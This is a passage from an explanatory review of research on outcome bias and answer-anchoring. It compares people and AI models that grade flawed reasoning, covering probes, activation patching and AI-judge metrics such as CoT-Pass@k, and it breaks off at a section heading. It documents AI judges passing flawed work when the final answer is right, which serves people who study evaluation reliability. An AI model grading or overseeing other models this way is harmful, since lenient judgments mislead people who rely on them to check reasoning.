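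Later work on timing also suggests that people don't just accept believable conclusions without checking them. In *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, Robison and Unsworth (2016) found that 157 participants took longer and made more mistakes when validity and believability conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses inspection times to argue that people become aware of such conflicts and need time to resolve them. However, an average over all the conflicting problems is weak evidence, because it includes valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and selective scrutiny also predicts extra checking for those.

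Alternatively, people may look at the steps but read or weigh them differently depending on the outcome. In Baron and Hershey's second experiment, 41 people rated the importance of arguments for and against each decision, such as the risk that the operation would kill the patient. After a good outcome, they gave the arguments in favour more weight relative to those against, but only when a doctor had decided on surgery. Baron and Hershey found no such shift for patients' decisions or for decisions about diagnostic tests, and could not explain why. In the gambles, the importance ratings shifted with the outcome that occurred but not reliably with the one the person had missed. They concluded that this mechanism explains at most part of the bias.

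Evans and colleagues' results fit a different version of this idea. The premises about cigarettes neither prove nor contradict the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Someone who is unsure what "necessarily follows" means may think a conclusion only has to be compatible with the premises, and then accept or reject it according to whether they believe it. Evans and colleagues thought that either this account or the imbalance in their materials explained the results better than selective scrutiny, but their data could not distinguish between the two. The reviewers' scores for identical Methods sections also suggest a change in how they read, although reviewers who skimmed would give the same scores.

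None of these experiments deliberately made a step ambiguous to see whether the result changed how graders interpreted it. The case of the physics instructors who filled in Student E's missing reasoning is closer, but it was uncontrolled.

People may also treat the outcome as evidence of the decision maker's competence. In Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment, 29 people predicted how good a decision maker each doctor would be, on a scale from 0 to 100. The instructions said that the doctor who made the decision never performed the procedure and had no information beyond what was on the page. Good outcomes still added 3.4 points after Baron and Hershey excluded everyone who thought outcomes were relevant to competence. One of the people excluded wrote that a good outcome shows that the doctor "has good luck with his decisions".

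That effect is small, and it doesn't show that people judged the doctor before the decision. The two biases correlated at 0.85 across participants, which is consistent with either order.

The fifth experiment used a choice to test competence. Baron asked 111 students in his own class on decision making to imagine another student betting for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. The other student could draw from an ordinary deck, which was half red, or from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards. In one condition, the student drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was right if the first card was black but a mistake if it was red, because a red card was evidence that the mystery deck held plenty of red cards.

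So the student who lost both bets had chosen better than the one who won both. Yet among the 29 people who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that student bet for them and 1 became less willing. Among the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

An impression of competence can affect a verdict even when it comes from something other than the outcome. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports an experiment in which 119 reviewers received the same fabricated manuscript, with or without the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend acceptance. It therefore seems plausible that a right answer makes a candidate look able and that the marker then trusts the working, but none of these experiments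 tested both steps together.

### When judging by outcomes is justified

The defence of judging by outcomes, which Hershey and Baron revisited in 1992, is that an outcome can be evidence about things the judge doesn't know. Their 1988 paper divides information into what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. Usually only the judge knows the outcome, so it can't bear directly on whether the decision was sensible at the time. But if a patient dies in surgery and the judge was never told the odds, the judge can reasonably suspect worse odds than if the patient had lived. This inference matters more when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators about what they knew.

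A judge can also learn about the odds from outcomes in a run of similar decisions, just as drawing a red card gives information about the mystery deck. There may be reasons to punish people more severely for worse results, but those reasons would not show that the decision itself was worse.

The defence is weakest for the roulette gambles, where nobody had any private information. It doesn't justify the judgements of the card player either, because the cards gave people a good reason to prefer the loser. In the bypass case, participants could have disbelieved the stated odds. Baron and Hershey reply that this would still be a bias unless participants had a good reason to disbelieve them.

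The anaesthetists have a better excuse, because a written case summary leaves out a lot, and a permanent injury might reasonably make an expert suspect that the care was worse than described. Some of the peer reviewers' behaviour is also defensible, since they may recommend a positive finding because it is more useful to readers. But the finding doesn't change whether a planted error is an error, or make one Methods section better than an identical one.

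Whether a syllogism is valid depends only on its wording, so the people judging it had all the information they needed. Someone who can't work out the logic might still guess that an argument is valid because its conclusion is believable. That could be sensible in everyday life, where good arguments probably have true conclusions more often than bad ones. It didn't help in these experiments, because half the believable conclusions came from invalid arguments.

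### What carries over to marking

A marker with a fully worked solution is in much the same position as someone judging a syllogism, because the steps are on the page. Private information matters only where the candidate has left something out, as Student E did. Seeing the process seems to help. In a performance appraisal study using a bankruptcy prediction task, Fisher and colleagues found that the outcome affected evaluators' judgements less when they could see how the person had reached the decision.

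A marker can see every step, which is a reason to expect less bias in marking than in the bypass case. But people judging syllogisms could also see all three statements of the argument, and when it was invalid, whether they believed the conclusion still moved their verdicts by half the scale or more. A marker may likewise fail to check the steps, or check them badly.

The sizes of these effects don't transfer directly to marking, partly because markers are right to give the final answer some weight. Evans and colleagues' participants were also new to syllogisms, whereas examiners do a familiar task with a mark scheme. The peer reviewers are closer to examiners in expertise, but a manuscript has no reference answer and its errors are harder to identify than an arithmetic error.

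Telling markers to disregard the answer would probably not be enough. The students who thought outcomes were irrelevant still showed the bias, as did the people given stricter instructions about logic.

The order of reading may matter more. Participants in the syllogism experiments accepted 54% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions when they talked through the premises before the conclusion, 73% when they mentioned only the conclusion, and 78% when they talked about the conclusion first and then the premises. They chose the order themselves, so the difference may have arisen because better reasoners preferred to start with the premises. Still, a GCSE examiner who checks the answer line against the mark scheme before reading the working is using the order associated with the most bias.

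## People and reasoning models grading the same flawed solutions

Most comparisons of human and AI graders have to draw on studies that used different solutions and rubrics. Sun and colleagues gave the same task to 195 American adults and nine AI judges. They recruited the adults through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. The judges were large reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of working before they answer.

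### Four ways to spoil a solution

The researchers took correct solutions, introduced errors into the working and left the final answer unchanged. Of the 1,001 flawed solutions, 479 come from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 522 from MATH (harder competition problems).

| Flaw | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | 258 | The question asks only how many pupils are doing homework. The solution uses a class of 24 and two fractions that the question never gives, and reaches 4. |
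| Missing steps | 228 | Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution says that 60 − 20 = 40 miles remain after the first stop, "so" he rode 25 miles between stops. |
| Shuffled steps | 259 | Jake watches a 52-hour show for 12, 4 and 6 hours, then for half that total. The solution opens with 22 + 11 = 33 and 52 − 33 = 19, and only afterwards works out the 22 and the 11. |
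| Circular reasoning | 256 | For 3x − 5 = 7, the solution declares that x must be 4 because only 4 keeps the equation in balance. |

The missing-premises example comes from the rubric, and the circular example comes from the instructions to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote the circular solutions. Those instructions also required the model to sound extremely confident.

A solution can have any of these flaws without containing a false calculation. Every line of Jake's solution is true, whereas Solution C to the class problem takes a third of the wrong number. The dataset therefore tests whether graders object to working that doesn't justify its answer, and is weaker evidence about whether they would catch a false step like C's.

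Everyone graded from 0 to 3 on the rubric that gives 3 marks to Solution A and 1 mark to its scrambled version. The instructions were to judge strictly by the validity of the reasoning, and they included no reference answer. Sun and colleagues counted any mark below 3 as catching the flaw. A grader who took off one mark for untidiness could therefore have been counted as catching it, but the models mostly gave 0 or 1 when they took off marks. The main exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave 19.9% of the flawed solutions a 2.

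Everyone also graded solutions from the two control sets, one sound with right answers and the other flawed with wrong answers.

### What people and models caught

Each person solved three problems and graded three solutions from each of the three sets, and never saw the same problem twice. This gave 585 responses per task. All the problems were at grade-school level. Participants could use a calculator and earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct response.

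They solved 80.8% of the problems. The table below compares their grading results with those of five of the models. The other four models caught between 25.2% and 83.4% of the flawed solutions with right answers. The last column gives the balanced accuracy on solutions with right answers, calculated from the other figures. It is a range for the models because they passed between 90% and 97% of the sound solutions.

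| Grader | Flawed, right answer: caught | Flawed, wrong answer: caught | Sound: passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.5% | 80.3% | 83.1% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% | over 90% | 90–97% | 87–90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% | over 90% | 90–97% | 84–88% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% | over 90% | 90–97% | 72–75% |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% | over 90% | 90–97% | 71–74% |
| o1 | 25.2% | over 90% | 90–97% | 58–61% |

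The gap between the two sets of flawed solutions is the best measure of answer-anchoring here. For people, it was statistically significant but small, at 5.8 points. For the models, it ranged from more than 6 points (Claude Fable 5) to more than 64 (o1).

Sun and colleagues put more weight on the gap between solving and grading. People were about 6 points worse at grading the flawed solutions with right answers than at solving such problems. The models solved nearly all the problems, but some missed about half the flaws when grading. This gap also depends on how well the grader solves problems, so a model that solved fewer would have a smaller gap without grading any better.

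People also rejected about 17% of the sound solutions, so some of their catches probably came from a general tendency to reject. Balanced accuracy accounts for this. By that measure, people were only moderately better than GPT 5 and DeepSeek R1, and worse than the two best models. This comparison is still rough because the models' totals include the harder competition problems.

Another reason to doubt that people resist right answers as well as the 5.8-point gap suggests is that many participants probably didn't know which answers were right. A right answer can only sway a grader who knows that it is right. Participants had no reference answer, and they took longer to solve a problem than to grade a solution, so many of them probably graded without working out the answer, unlike a reasoning model. Trained markers with a mark scheme would know the answer, so they might anchor more than these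 volunteers, even though they know more about marking.

Detection depended heavily on the type of flaw. The models missed shuffled and missing steps most often, and the two best models gained their lead mainly on missing premises and shuffled steps. People did little better than chance on missing steps.

### Solving first, then confirming

To find out why the models failed, Sun and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classify the working that each grader wrote before its verdict. For closed models, Haiku had to use the summaries of it that the developers provide. Haiku labelled whether the grader had solved the problem itself or traced the student's steps, and whether the grader had missed the flaw, excused it or rejected the solution because of it.

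For a substantial share of solutions, the graders worked out their own answer and compared it with the student's. When the answers matched, they often missed or excused the flaw, but they rarely did so when the student's answer was wrong.

When GPT-5.4 graded Jake's solution, for example, it began by noting that 19 hours was correct, then recalculated each day's viewing and confirmed the student's numbers. It called the order "not ideal" but found no real flaw, and gave the solution a 3. DeepSeek R1 found that Henry's solution never mentions the 15 miles, but concluded that the student must have used the figure "internally". It called the omission minor and also gave a 3.

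DeepSeek R1's excuse closely resembles the physics instructors' descriptions of what Student E "had in mind". The excuse may also be true of a real student, since it is hard to get 25 from 40 without subtracting 15. The models are more like those instructors than like the Prolific volunteers, because the models and instructors can immediately identify the missing step.

These classifications are fairly rough. On 100 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, Haiku's labels for whether the grader had solved the problem first matched theirs 73% of the time, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Haiku labelled 47 cases as solving first, and the researchers labelled 38. The definition of solving first also included glossing over the student's steps, so it already contained part of the conclusion. The researchers also present GPT-5.4's grading as completely missing the flaw, although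 GPT-5.4 had commented on the scrambled order.

Solving a problem before grading it is fine in itself, and should even help with missing premises, since an honest attempt would show that the question can't be solved. Graders go wrong if they then treat a matching answer as a reason to stop checking.

### When thinking reduces the bias

Reasoning models also judge syllogisms, the arguments that Evans and colleagues used to show that people accept bad logic when they believe the conclusion. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, ran a similar test on ten language models. They measured the bias with a "content effect":

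CE = ½ (Δvalid + Δinvalid)

Δvalid is how much more accurate a model is on valid arguments when the conclusion is plausible. Δinvalid is how much more accurate it is on invalid arguments when the conclusion is implausible. A score of 1 means plausibility alone decides the verdict, and 0 means it has no effect.

Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.348 when it had to answer immediately and 0.096 when it could reason step by step. Qwen3-14B's score fell from 0.213 to 0.014. The same formula gives scores of about 0.65, 0.39 and 0.50 for the people in Evans and colleagues' three experiments, although they judged a different set of arguments.

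The bias also took a different form in the models. The plausibility of a conclusion swayed Evans and colleagues' participants most when the argument was invalid. When answering immediately, Qwen3-14B wrongly accepted only 9% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, but wrongly rejected 39% of valid arguments with implausible ones. A grader with the same bias would mark Solution B harshly.

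Another comparison suggests that the two biases don't go together. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models and found them on average 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20B, the difference was only 0.8 points. Yet when Sun and colleagues examined the same model in detail, it accepted most of the solutions with shuffled or missing steps.

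One possible explanation is that reasoning provides different information in the two tasks. A model can judge whether "some dogs are cats" is plausible without reasoning, so reasoning can only help it check the logic. In a mathematics problem, the model has to reason to work out whether the final answer is right. More reasoning may therefore give it more evidence about the answer, which could influence a verdict that should rest on the steps. None of these studies tested this directly, for instance by giving the same model syllogisms and worked solutions and varying how long it could reason.

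### Probing the model's activations

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that what a model writes may not reflect how it reaches its verdict, so they examined the internal workings of four open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. They gave these models a shorter prompt that asked only for "Correct" or "Incorrect" and told them to fail any solution with gaps, invalid steps or invented premises, even if the final answer was right.

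A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Sun and colleagues trained one to separate sound solutions that GPT-oss-20B had passed from flawed ones that it had failed. The probe was right about 89% of the time on new solutions of both kinds, but it usually classed flawed solutions as sound when the model had passed them. Sun and colleagues conclude that a right answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning.

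A simpler reading is that the probe learned to predict the model's verdict, because the model would pass every sound solution in the training examples and fail every flawed one. If so, the probe was bound to misjudge flawed solutions that the model passed.

The mix of flaws could also have misled it. The table below shows how often three of the models caught each flaw, and how often a probe caught it after training on all three groups of solutions.

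| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: model, probe | Qwen3-4B: model, probe | Qwen3-235B: model, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94%, 97% | 88%, 96% | 100%, 98% |
| Missing premises | 68%, 66% | 63%, 68% | 73%, 78% |
| Shuffled steps | 23%, 84% | 17%, 84% | 50%, 93% |
| Missing steps | 41%, 57% | 14%, 66% | 38%, 70% |

If GPT-oss-20B's rates hold for the whole dataset, circular solutions made up about 42% of the flawed solutions it rejected but only 4% of those it accepted. A probe that had mostly learned to recognise pompous, empty prose would therefore do well on the rejected solutions and badly on the accepted ones.

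When a solution's steps are shuffled, the model's activations evidently carry information about the scrambled order even if the model passes the solution. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the models detect the flaw and then excuse it because the answer is right. But a model can register that lines are out of order without treating that as an error, and GPT-5.4 wrote roughly this about Jake's solution.

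They also followed the probe's output while the models were thinking. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B eventually passed, the estimated probability that the model represented the reasoning as valid began near 50% and climbed above 80% just before the verdict. The model could be confirming the answer and then finding reasons to approve the solution. The probe could also be tracking the model's decision as it forms, whatever the reasons for it.

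### Patching in a wrong answer

Probes can only show what information is present, so Sun and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They took flawed solutions that a model had passed, raised the answer by one and recorded the activations at the answer. They then reran the model on the original solutions, substituting the recorded activations at that point, so that the model processed the right answer in the text as if it were the wrong one.

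They compared this with simply changing the answer in the text. The table shows how often each change turned a pass into a fail.

| Model | Answer changed in the text | Activations patched in all layers | Activations patched in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

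Patching all layers had about the same effect as changing the text, so it adds little to that simpler test. The single-layer results are more informative about the mechanism because they suggest that the activations where the probe worked best help determine the verdict.

So most of these passes depended on the answer being right. But a model can fail an off-by-one answer without detecting the flaw in the reasoning. GPT-oss-20B, for example, had passed a circular solution to an algebra problem. Given the patched answer, it calculated that the leading term should be 21a⁵, not 22a⁵, and failed the solution for the wrong coefficient. Its output didn't mention the circular reasoning. The researchers present this as a shift to strict rejection, so the rise in strict rejections after patching doesn't show that the models had begun to detect the flaws.

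A model might overlook a flaw because the answer is right, or it might overlook the flaw for some other reason and check the answer separately. Either would produce the flips in the table. Changing the answers of sound solutions as well would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that rejected those just as often would probably be reacting only to the wrong number.

Sun and colleagues found no significant difference in flip rates between the four kinds of flaw. The rates ranged from 40% to 67%, though the rates for Qwen3-235B seem to come from patching a single layer. Sun and colleagues argue from this that the failure requires a right answer, whatever the flaw. But a model that simply detects a wrong number would also flip at much the same rate for every kind of flaw.

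After the researchers changed the answer in the text, Qwen3-4B still passed about half of the solutions and GPT-oss-20B about 30%. These solutions now had both flawed reasoning and a wrong answer, so a correct answer can't explain why the models passed them. Weak checking explains some of the leniency, especially in the smaller models.

Sun and colleagues think the answer is only part of the cause and combines with flaws that models tend to overlook anyway. They suspect the root of the problem is training that rewards right answers, but they didn't compare models with different training.

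### Which flaws deserve to lose marks

Some of the disagreement may be about standards. A teacher might reasonably give full marks to Henry's solution, which omits the line 40 − 15 = 25. The physics teaching assistants were similarly generous to Student E's three lines, and the Prolific volunteers did not object to about half of the missing steps.

The rubric does not rule this out. Its top mark is for a question "answered accurately and completely", which a grader could read as referring to the final answer. The rubric includes worked examples of missing premises and shuffled steps, but none of missing steps or circular reasoning.

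Mistakes on shuffled steps are harder to excuse in the models that received the full rubric, because it includes a scrambled solution and gives it 1 mark. The open models received a shorter prompt that lists gaps, invalid steps and invented premises but doesn't mention the order of the lines, so their low scores on shuffled steps are easier to defend than their low scores on missing steps.

Missing steps may also be hard to notice for a reason unrelated to the final answer. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at identifying text removed from a document, and that marking each gap with a placeholder helps considerably. It attributes the difficulty to the models' attention mechanism, which works on text that is present and has nothing to attend to in a gap.

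Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in a task with no final answer. They asked AI judges to check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the judges scored it below an otherwise identical correct note 79% to 94% of the time. When a note was missing a fact, they scored it lower only 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance.

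Changing the wording of the prompt or taking a vote among judges didn't solve the problem. Having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more. The better of two versions of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the correct ones.

Omission blindness is a plausible rival explanation for Sun and colleagues' results on missing steps. The mistakes in the wrong-answer controls, such as a bad calculation, give a grader a line to object to. Omission blindness explains the results on shuffled steps less well, because nothing is missing from those solutions.

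### Spotting errors in moral explanations

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) also gave people and models the same flawed reasoning, but about moral questions. Each of 800 online workers saw a picture of a social situation, an AI-written explanation and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The explanation was either clean or had one planted error (an omitted step, a contradiction or an invented detail). The workers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

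They flagged 39.4% of the omissions, 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the inventions, along with 15.5% of the clean explanations. Six models that can process images were also worst at catching omissions, flagging 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of inventions.

Park and colleagues ran a model judge five times on each explanation. It caught every contradiction in all five runs, but only 42% of the omissions in at least one run. They suggest that omissions are hard for both people and models to catch because there is no specific text to point to. They concede that readers may have thought some omitted steps too obvious to state.

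Doctors may be better than laypeople at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which physicians reviewing clinical notes caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors. Physicians have a clear idea of what a note should contain, while a layperson reading about a moral dilemma may not know what should be there.

The wording of the prompt also made a large difference. A model judge asked to look for "a factual or logical error" found 31% of omissions. When given definitions of the three error types, it found 79%, and false alarms on clean explanations stayed at 20%. When also told to look for missing premises, it found 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. The jump from 31% to 79% suggests that the judge could find many of the omissions but had not counted them as errors.

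Park and colleagues crossed the errors with verdicts that either matched the benchmark's label or contradicted it. That supplies the combination that Sun and colleagues left out, sound reasoning with a wrong answer. These are the shares of explanations that people flagged:

| Verdict | Clean | Omission | Contradiction | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | 4% | 31% | 55% | 51% |
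| Contradicts the label | 27% | 48% | 82% | 78% |

People flagged fewer errors when the verdict was right, as answer-anchoring predicts, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the detection rate leaves 27, 51 and 47 points for the three errors when the verdict was right, and 21, 55 and 51 points when it was wrong. A right verdict seems to have made people less likely to report an error, whether or not there was one, without making them noticeably worse at telling flawed explanations from clean ones.

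Some objections to clean explanations may have been reasonable, since an argument for a wrong verdict probably contains an error. Moral verdicts are also easier to dispute than mathematical answers. Still, the same shift could account for part of the gap in a mathematics study, and the study would need to include sound solutions that end in wrong answers to detect it.

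## AI judges when steps and answers are altered separately

Taşaltı and colleagues tested sound steps paired with a wrong answer, a combination that Sun and colleagues left out. The test was part of their audit of CoT-Pass@k, a published metric that relies on an AI judge to approve a model's reasoning.

### A metric that relies on a judge

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem reaches the right answer. To estimate it, researchers draw n solutions from a model, count the c solutions with right answers, and calculate

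Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k solutions picked at random from the n all have wrong answers.

Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success. To correct this, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoT-Pass@k, where "CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning. The formula is the same, except that c counts only solutions with a right answer and reasoning that the judge approves. If a model gets the right answer in two of four attempts and the judge approves the reasoning in one of them, Pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83%, and CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

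The metric came out of a dispute about reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers. Models trained this way beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often catch up when both get many attempts. Some researchers concluded that the training adds no new reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues suspected that the base models reached many of their right answers through bad reasoning. When they counted only approved solutions to two years of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model stayed ahead even at 1,024 attempts.

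That result depends on the judge, a small model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues had it judge each solution several times and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

### Five versions of each solution

Taşaltı and colleagues took 720 solutions with right answers, written by two Qwen3.5 models. The problems came from the 2026 AIME in English, Portuguese and Turkish, a Turkish olympiad and Portuguese school exams. A simple program then produced five versions of each solution:

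- Clean: the original solution.
- Wrong number: one number around the middle of the solution changes, and the final answer stays right. The program never picked a number that appears in the question or the answer.
- End removed: the last quarter of the steps disappears, and the right answer follows on a new line.
- Wrong answer: only the final answer changes.
- Consistent wrong answer: the same wrong number replaces the right answer wherever it occurs, so the steps appear to support it.

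Each wrong number was a near miss, such as the original plus one or the original with two digits swapped. The judges were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and R1-distill, the small model that Wen and colleagues used. They received the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The prompt, also from Wen and colleagues, told them to put a strong emphasis on the reasoning and to look for errors even if the final answer was correct. Each judge gave three verdicts on every version, and the table shows how often approvals outnumbered rejections.

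| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Wrong number, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| End removed, right answer | 85% | 92% | 87% |
| Wrong answer | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Consistent wrong answer | 25% | 54% | 62% |

A wrong number in the middle steps made no measurable difference to any judge. Removing a quarter of the steps led to a drop of 3 to 8 percentage points. That drop may overstate how well the judges followed the argument, because the cut left a visible break in the text. Changing only the final answer led to a drop of 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 for Qwen3.6.

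### Agreement between the steps and the answer

Qwen3.6 accepted the consistent wrong-answer version 20 points more often than the inconsistent one, and V4-Flash about 7 points more often, although the consistent version contains more errors. If the judges had looked only at whether the answer was right, they would have accepted both versions equally often. They apparently give some credit just because the steps and the answer agree.

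Agreement between steps and answer can't be the whole explanation. The clean solutions have it too, and Qwen3.6 accepted 98% of them but only 54% of the wrong solutions whose steps and answers agreed. It may have solved the problem itself or detected an arithmetic error such as "24 − 20 = 5". Taşaltı and colleagues say agreement dominates the verdicts of both larger judges. That is a fair description of Qwen3.6, but restoring agreement recovered only about 7 of the 75 points that V4-Flash had taken off for a wrong answer.

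Qwen3.6 also seems to do some checking, since it accepted 71% of consistent wrong answers that were within 1% of the right one but only 26% of those that were more than double it. The size of the error hardly mattered when only the last line changed, presumably because a small mismatch between the steps and the answer is as easy to see as a large one.

R1-distill accepted most wrong answers and was stricter about the consistent ones. It also gave mixed verdicts on 22% of the clean solutions that it judged three times. It looks more like a weak judge than an anchored one. None of the three judges is a flagship model, and Sun and colleagues found large differences between judges, so the strongest current models might do better.

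The judges were right to reject answers that didn't match the steps, so the evidence that they anchor on answers is that they accepted solutions with wrong numbers in the intermediate steps. But Taşaltı and colleagues never put the same wrong number into a solution with a wrong answer, so we can't tell whether the right answer made the judges miss it. The prompt asked for a list of errors, so a follow-up could check whether judges mention the altered number more often when the answer is also wrong.

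### Fluent reasoning for wrong answers

Ordinary model output can resemble consistent wrong answers, as when a model argues smoothly for a false conclusion. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi asked judges whether an answer was right, with and without the reasoning behind it. The judges had to reply without reasoning first. The table, calculated from the published figures, shows how often they accepted wrong answers to factual questions.

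| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers: alone, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers: alone, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50%, 86% | 23%, 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30%, 29% | 17%, 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29%, 8% | 12%, 63% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the weaker model's reasoning to catch that model's mistakes, but found the stronger model's reasoning persuasive. GPT-4o accepted about one in six of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers without seeing the reasoning, and nearly nine in ten after seeing it.

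Reasoning may mislead judges less in mathematics, because a judge can check a calculation from the text but can't check a fact it doesn't know. On 140 competition answers by Qwen3-8B, half of them wrong, showing the reasoning raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers only from 1% to 9%, but raised Qwen3-8B's from 53% to 84%.

Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o accepted 49% of all answers without these sentences, 18% when they came at the start of the reasoning, and 39% when they came at the end. Making more of the inserted sentences false did not consistently lower acceptance, so the judges may have been reacting more to the interruption than to the errors.

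### What the judge adds to the metric

If a judge approves nearly every solution with a right answer, CoT-Pass@k will be almost the same as Pass@k. Taşaltı and colleagues compared the two at 64 attempts, with Qwen3.6 as the judge. CoT-Pass@64 was on average 19.7 points lower than Pass@64 for older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points lower for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. For one of the newer models, the two scores were identical on all four sets of problems.

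Part of this shrinkage could be because the newer models reason better. Of the solutions that reached the right answer, Qwen3.6 approved 62% from the older models and 95% from the newer ones. But Qwen3.6 misses planted errors, so we can't tell from its approval rates whether the reasoning improved.

The metric also becomes very easy to pass when a model often gets the right answer, because a problem counts as solved at 64 attempts if the judge approves one right-answer solution. The newer models usually had dozens of these per problem, and where they had at least 33, the judge rejected all of them in only 1 of 287 cases. The older models usually had eight or fewer, and the judge rejected all of them in 80 of 116 cases. This explains only part of the difference, because where only one or two of the 64 attempts reached the right answer, the judge still approved 66% of the newer models' right-answer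 solutions and 23% of the older models'.

The older models' results also show that the judges do react to the steps. Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of those solutions, even though all of them had right answers. Wen and colleagues read many of the solutions by a Qwen2.5 base model and found that it frequently reached right answers through flawed reasoning. So a judge may catch a glaring flaw but miss a single wrong number. If so, its approval is poor evidence that every line is correct.

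### Is one wrong number a flaw?

The solutions to the competition problems were typically 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If one number in the middle is off by one and the next line uses the right value, a reasonable teacher might treat it as a typo.

The altered number may not be part of the main argument. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces how the steps in reasoning models' work depend on one another. Of the errors it identifies, 14.4% led to a wrong answer and 6.0% fed into an answer that was still right. The other 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of thought, in which case overlooking the error does little harm.

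A stricter marker would still count the error. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), human annotators judged the answer and the reasoning as separate questions, and they had to mark the first false statement even if the solution later corrected it. The prompt for the AI judges was also strict and listed calculation errors among the faults to look for.

Taşaltı and colleagues reply that leniency about slips can't explain why two judges accepted a wrong answer more often when it matched the steps. They are right, but their reply supports only the finding about agreement between steps and answer, because a judge could give too much credit for that agreement and still be reasonable in forgiving a stray number.

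Mittal and Arike (2026) give better evidence in *C2-Faith* that judges can notice such changes. They took 450 solutions to competition problems in which human labellers had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one step in each so that it no longer followed. In 130 cases, the rewrite changed only numbers, such as "5! = 120" to "4! = 24". OpenAI's o4-mini caught 93% of these 130.

In that test, o4-mini was given the solution only up to the altered step, so it had no final answer to rely on. It also had much less text to process than Taşaltı and colleagues' judges, and the step to check was already identified. Any of these differences could have contributed to its success.

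### Detecting an error and finding it

Mittal and Arike also gave judges the whole solution, with every later step unchanged, and asked them to name the first step that didn't follow or report that there was none. They ran both tests on the original solutions as well, to count false alarms.

| Judge | One step: altered flagged, sound flagged | Whole solution: altered flagged, sound flagged | Whole solution: named the right step |
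|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83%, 11% | 89%, 55% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95%, 30% | 88%, 49% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 92%, 10% | 94%, 40% | 68% |

The judges flagged about nine in ten altered solutions, but they also flagged 40% to 55% of the sound ones. Their balanced accuracy was 83% to 91% on single steps and only 67% to 77% on whole solutions.

When the judges flagged an altered solution, they named the wrong step 28% to 37% of the time, so a rejection is weak evidence that a judge has found the flaw. The wrongly named step tended to be too early, and Mittal and Arike suggest that the judges stopped at the first step that looked suspicious.

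These judges objected far more often than those in the CoT-Pass@k audit, which accepted more than nine in ten solutions with a wrong number in the middle. The wording of the task probably matters, because a judge asked to name a faulty step is more likely to look for one. The solutions were also shorter, and a model had written the errors to break the logic. Still, these judges objected even when the end of the solution was intact. Mittal and Arike never changed the final answer, so we can't tell from their results whether a wrong one would have led the judges to flag even more.

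The same judges scored solutions with missing steps much too highly. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of a solution, the judges still gave it an average of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4 for completeness. A copy of GPT-4.1 with access to the deleted steps gave 2.2.

### Right answers with flawed reasoning in unedited solutions

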